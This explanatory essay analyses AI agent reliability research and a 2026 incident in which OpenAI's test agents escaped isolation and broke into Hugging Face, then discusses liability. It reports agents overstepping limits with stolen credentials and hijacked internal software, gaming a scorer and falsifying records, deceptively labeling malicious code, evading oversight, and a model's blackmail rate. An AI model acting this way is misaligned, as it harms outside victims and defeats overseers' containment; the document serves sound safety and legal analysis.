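An agent can do damage without aiming at anything harmful. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), submitted to the US government, states that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". It draws on tests of 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs. It gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. The airline then has no dependable refund policy, and a customer can keep asking until the agent approves the refund.

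The group explains its measures in a paper that now covers 15 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. If $\hat p_t$ is the fraction of attempts at task $t$ that succeed, and $T$ is the number of tasks, the consistency of outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2.$$

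A task that an agent always completes or always fails contributes 1, and one that it completes three times out of five contributes 0.04. Other measures compare which actions an agent takes, their order, and how much time and money it spends.

Even the newest models were only modestly consistent. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Consistency matters because two agents with the same success rate can need very different precautions. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always fails on the same tenth of its tasks scores 1 for consistency, and its owner can give those tasks to someone else. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of failing on each task, it scores about 0.64, and its owner can't predict which tasks it will fail.

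The Princeton group is right that an agent that fails at random can be a threat, but such an agent is closer to faulty equipment than to an adversary. The group's evidence therefore supports calling it a threat source more than a threat actor. Consistency doesn't prove that an agent is safe either, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, a perfectly consistent agent can still pursue goals its user doesn't share.

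Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is systematic. They used the statistical identity

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes have no consistent direction scores 1.

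Hägele and colleagues gave several models from 2025 science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models. They expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

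The measure can make deliberate acts look accidental if they are rare. Suppose the right behavior is never to blackmail anyone and a model does it with probability $p$. Then the bias squared is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, and error-incoherence is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p.$$

By this measure, Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate has an incoherence of 0.04 and Qwen3-235B's 9% rate has an incoherence of 0.91. But Qwen's blackmail may have been just as calculated when it happened, because rare behavior can still be deliberate.

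The choice of tasks matters too. Hägele and colleagues scored programming by how many tests the code passed, so an agent that passed by cheating would have been scored as making no error. They believe the training objectives for their tasks largely matched what people wanted, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate where the objectives were wrong. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues found a very systematic pattern when a model believed the grader rewarded something its developers didn't want.

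### Alike in tests, different afterward

The best reason to care about a model's internal goals is that two models can behave alike in every test and differently afterward. Højmark and colleagues contrast a model that does what its developers intend with one that does what the grader rewards. Let $D$ be what the developers want, $G$ what the grader rewards, and $a(x)$ the action that best achieves $x$. The models choose $a(D)$ and $a(G)$. As long as

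$$D = G,$$

they do exactly the same thing, and no number of tests will separate them. More training won't either, because both already get full marks. They come apart when the grader makes a mistake or when nobody is grading. A threat model based only on test results would give both the same rating.

This argument shows that a defender needs to know more than how a model has behaved, but not that the defender needs to know whether the model has genuine goals in the philosopher's sense. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. The cars had no goals, but regulators still needed to know what the software's behavior depended on. With an AI agent, the equivalent is knowing what stays constant when the situation changes, such as doing what the developers want or doing what scores well.

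Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior. They leave open whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

The reason a model seeks reward could still matter after deployment. If it seeks approval only to avoid being retrained, it has no reason to keep pleasing graders once they can no longer affect it. If it seeks approval for its own sake, it may keep trying to please them, or try to take control of the scoring. The two models would behave alike while the graders were in charge, and giving up that control to test them would be reckless. Evidence from inside the model would therefore be especially valuable, such as a state that researchers could alter to change which outcomes the model works toward. A functionalist might call that state a genuine goal. Searle could deny that it was about anything but still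 use it to decide which passwords the agent should have.

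## Who was the threat actor in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and who answers for it?

If a threat actor is whoever or whatever starts a harmful course of action, the threat actor was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody at the company told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI still answers for the attack, because it built the agents and chose the conditions of the test. The law has long held people responsible for harm that starts with their animals or employees, so calling the agents the threat actor need not excuse the company, as some critics fear it does.

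### From an unknown attacker to OpenAI's own agents

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, 2026, before it knew who was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to "the actor" and "the attacker" and describes a campaign that a system of AI agents ran from start to finish. The company didn't know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had "jailbroken", meaning tricked out of its safety restrictions, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without such restrictions. Both guesses seem to assume an outsider who chose the model and aimed it at Hugging Face.

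On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model it never planned to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw that it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a way out and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13.

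OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the answers to the test, describing them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different main motive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. The agents kept going because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many couldn't use it, because by the benchmark authors' estimate, 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. So the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they broke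 into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a scorer. The agents could have earned full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

An analyst who thought the agents wanted answers would have predicted that they would stop once they had them. Dennett's method attributes beliefs as well as desires, and here a false belief explains why the agents carried on.

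Parts of Hugging Face's first account have held up. AI agents ran the whole campaign, and the remark that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" was close to the truth, given the missing safeguards. The guesses about the model were wrong. Hugging Face kept using the same terms after learning who was responsible, and its later technical timeline counts about 17,600 "attacker actions". It did correct the duration. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face.

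The singular "attacker" has proved less accurate, because METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. But roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so Salvaggio's warning about mistaking many runs of one model for many minds applies here. An investigator reconstructing the attack has to follow individual agents, because they did different jobs and sometimes disagreed, but someone writing a threat model would do better to list the AI model.

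### What the agents wrote about their reasons

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the 533 agents that had been using this improvised message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it, though some may have done so only briefly.

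METR used AI models to sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
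| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis found that about 60% of these agents focused mainly on the scorer, while about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than false.

Many agents recognized that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack went beyond the intended task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

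Scruples occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the others whether to email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). No agent alerted a human, and METR's search found at most six that considered it.

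Some agents also ran experiments for the group that could ruin their own chances of passing. This counts against the simplest account of their goals, that each agent wanted only to pass its own test. But many of these agents had already seen a flag by illegitimate means and thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One such agent still had a very large budget left when it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a 20% chance of spoiling its own task.

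The cooperation may have come from training. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose.

### Can written reasoning reveal a motive?

METR had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Its investigators couldn't read them all, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one assistant's summary didn't make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labeled it harmless diagnostics. METR found no case of an assistant lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

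The evidence is also thinner for some findings than for others. The counts of agents that communicated and agents that attacked come from extensive records of what agents did. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds comes from quotations and scans of only 10 to 30 records at a time. METR didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and it limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

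The agents tampered with some of the evidence by faking actions in about 7% of the records, apparently as small tests of whether they could mislead the scorer. They showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on it. This is a modest reason to trust the reasoning more than the agents' messages to outsiders.

Even an accurate record of the agents' reasoning wouldn't show whether their stated reasons caused the attack or they were playing a role. One agent reacted to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", as a character in a thriller might. An experiment that varied the agents' beliefs, like the one by Højmark and colleagues, could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can't run one on the research model, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, but they could still try it with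 GPT-5.6 Sol by telling some agents that a scorer will read their records and others that the scorer will check only the flag.

The agents' actions support the reasons they gave. Agents that already had the right flag kept working on the scorer. One of the main organizers asked others to look for any link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none. But its record ends soon afterward, so it may simply have reached the end of its run.

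### Where each reading stops

Fatimah (2026) attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, although the company's statement that day didn't use the word.

Two experts disagreed about the word "rogue" in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected it: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that a model had developed malicious goals of its own. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

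Security writers focused more on what was new for defenders. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the speed and autonomy of "the operator — human or model" were new, and recommends familiar precautions such as limiting what each account can do. The security company Secure Blink called the incident an internal evaluation failure "rather than an external threat-actor campaign". Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called it an "accidental cyberattack".

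The agents were insiders in OpenAI's threat model, because the company had given them access, but outsiders in Hugging Face's, because they used stolen credentials. They were still outsiders to Hugging Face after OpenAI's announcement.

Applying the four claims from the start of this reference separates these readings more clearly than the word "rogue" does.

There is strong evidence that the attack started with the agents. Their instructions told each of them to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. According to METR, the search for Hugging Face credentials probably began on July 9 with the agent that had started the main message board. It had noticed a restricted dataset that might be useful and asked the others for help. Most of the 700 agents joined later, after others had shown that the attack worked. No human took part in these exchanges.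 OpenAI made an attack more likely by giving the agents impossible tasks, leaving out safeguards and assigning them to break into software, but none of this directed them to Hugging Face.

Woodward's remark is true only if "something" means the test as a whole. OpenAI asked the agents to break into certain programs in a certain way, but they broke into another company, Hugging Face.

*The agents' behavior was goal-directed.* The evidence for this is also strong. When Hugging Face blocked some agents as bots, they looked for other ways in. Before the attack, the group had tried to replace the programs it was supposed to exploit, falsify its records and interfere with the scoring. These efforts had little in common except that each could have produced a passing score, so treating the agents as trying to get past the scorer explains actions that would otherwise look unrelated.

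It remains unsettled whether the agents had a genuine goal. METR studied records of what the agents wrote and did, not the model's internal states, and nobody has published an experiment that identifies a state driving the attack. A functionalist could reasonably think a genuine goal is likely because the agents' plans changed with their beliefs. A skeptic could reply that those beliefs are themselves part of the text the agents wrote.

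The evidence doesn't show that the agents meant harm or deserve blame. If they had intentions, they intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, and some of them knew that they had no permission. That would be intent in the wider sense, but nothing in METR's findings suggests that they wanted to damage Hugging Face, as malicious intent would require. They resemble the reckless employee in Intel's catalog of attackers, who knowingly gets around a safeguard to finish a job. Blame would also require that the agents could answer for their conduct, and the incident provides no evidence that they could.

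In its August report on the incident, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of trying to solve the test. The California Attorney General blamed OpenAI in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November.

| Reading | Did the attack start with the agents? | Was it goal-directed? | Did they have a genuine goal? | Who meant harm or deserves blame? |
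|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woodward** | No, they did what OpenAI asked | Yes | Not addressed | Mild criticism of OpenAI |
| **Hobbhahn** | Yes | Yes | No malicious one | OpenAI had a duty to contain them |
| **SANS Internet Storm Center** | Yes, the model was the operator | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| **METR** | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Agents knew it was out of scope, but no verdict on blame |
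| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | Harm was a by-product |
| **California Attorney General** | Yes | Yes | Not addressed | OpenAI |

None of these readings depends on the third claim. People still disagree about whether the agents or OpenAI's instructions started the attack, and about how much to blame the company.

### Does naming the agents excuse their makers?

The accountability objection is that calling a model an actor shifts responsibility away from the people who built it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the stochastic parrots paper, raised it in a March 2023 statement. They were responding to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned about "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language wrongly assigns agency to the systems, and that accountability belongs with the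 builders.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar point when he announced the lawsuit: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The worry is reasonable, because a story about what the agents did can easily omit what people did beforehand. OpenAI's August report includes several decisions and missed signals that didn't appear in its first announcement:

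- **May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- **July 5:** After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software.
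- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, having fixed the flaw that the agents had used.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the message board. Someone who read only that "rogue agents" had escaped wouldn't learn any of this, and might conclude that no one could have foreseen the attack.

But the objection assumes that one choice of words decides who is responsible. Hobbhahn called the agents rogue and, in the same interview, said of OpenAI, "You have to be able to contain it." OpenAI, which has the most to gain from blaming its models, doesn't call them threat actors. In its August report, it uses that term for outsiders who might adopt groups of attacking agents in future. It describes its own agents' conduct as unintended and unexpected, which can excuse a company at least as well as "rogue" can, because people often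 forgive accidents.

Leaving the agents out can also produce mistakes. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, OpenAI "released" an experimental model that then broke into several networks. The sentence makes the company the actor, but OpenAI never released the model; it was testing it internally and failed to contain it. A regulator trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because stricter rules for releasing models wouldn't have applied.

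The accountability objection is therefore a good reason for incident reports to name the relevant human decisions as well as the agents, but it is a weak argument about how to classify the agents. A report could say, for example, that about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had resumed two days after finding that earlier agents had taken control of its software.

### Liability without intent

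A machine without intentions could also create a gap in the law. The main US anti-hacking statute applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. If someone at OpenAI had directed the break-in, prosecutors could try to prove that person's intent. But nobody at the company seems to have intended it, and the agents either had no intentions or had intentions that the statute doesn't recognize. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

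The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin address this gap in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, but still call them agents, in the legal sense of something that acts on another's behalf. Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended, so a company might escape liability by having a program do what an employee would otherwise have done. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, under which courts compare conduct with what a reasonable party would have done, regardless of anyone's intentions. Courts already use such standards when they require reasonable care, presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their acts, or impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would have to meet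 these standards.

Skeptics can accept much of this position, because it holds people responsible and doesn't attribute a mind to the machine. But some skeptics reject its claim that the machine is the actor.

The law on dangerous animals works similarly. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. The same rule applies to a dog's owner who knew the dog had dangerous tendencies. (Some places, including California, make owners liable for bites even without that knowledge.) Courts look at the dog's tendencies and what the owner knew about them, and don't have to decide whether the dog wanted to hurt anyone.

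These rules don't apply directly to software, but they suggest useful questions about OpenAI. Its agents had gotten onto the internet without permission in May and taken over internal software in June. METR reports that OpenAI called the research model the "highly-persistent internal model". The name may date from after the attack, but OpenAI had ample evidence of the tendency before it resumed testing.

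The law on employees is closer in one respect, because employees are actors in the fullest sense. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer had forbidden them. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had told its bus drivers not to race or obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and caused a crash. The English court held the company liable because he was doing its work, though in a prohibited way. It could do so without denying that the driver had acted. OpenAI's agents likewise broke their instructions while trying to pass the test that OpenAI had given them.

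However, the comparison also gives developers a possible defense. Employers usually aren't liable when an employee abandons the job for purely private ends. A developer might argue that an agent had likewise abandoned its task for goals of its own, and then it would matter whether those goals were genuine. The defense would be weak in this case, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. It should probably fail in other cases too. An employee who leaves the job to commit a wrong can be sued for it, but an AI agent has no money and no legal standing, so victims might have no one to sue. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this result because it doesn't let a company lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

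### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Neither claim ordinarily requires proof that anyone meant harm. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people lost because of them and pay penalties of up to \$2,500 per violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

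The complaint dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Yet it also treats the agents as actors, alleging that they "launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face". In the next sentence, it calls the event "OpenAI's attack". Lawyers can use both descriptions because OpenAI can be answerable for an attack that the agents carried out.

California's case even depends on the agents' ability to act. The California Attorney General alleges that the models "do not behave predictably and can often take destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks, and that OpenAI knew this. Testing the models in a leaky environment would be much less dangerous if they were tools that did only what someone told them. So a maker has a stronger duty to contain a system that starts harmful actions more readily.

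The models can be unpredictable and the attack still predictable, because one can foresee a kind of event without foreseeing its details. A dog's owner may know that it bites without knowing whom it will bite next. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But its agents had already reached the internet and used other people's credentials in May, so another break-in of some kind was a realistic possibility.

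OpenAI has called the incident "unprecedented". That word and "unexpected" are likely to matter more to its defense than "actor", because a company may avoid some kinds of liability if it couldn't reasonably have anticipated the harm. But the incident may have been both unprecedented and foreseeable. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it makes the attack look more foreseeable.

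Some of the state's allegations are in dispute. In its complaint, the state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has cooperated with the attorney general and published detailed reports. If the state's figure is right, the full list of incidents would be useful beyond the lawsuit, because it could show how often these agents start something harmful and what they do when someone blocks them.
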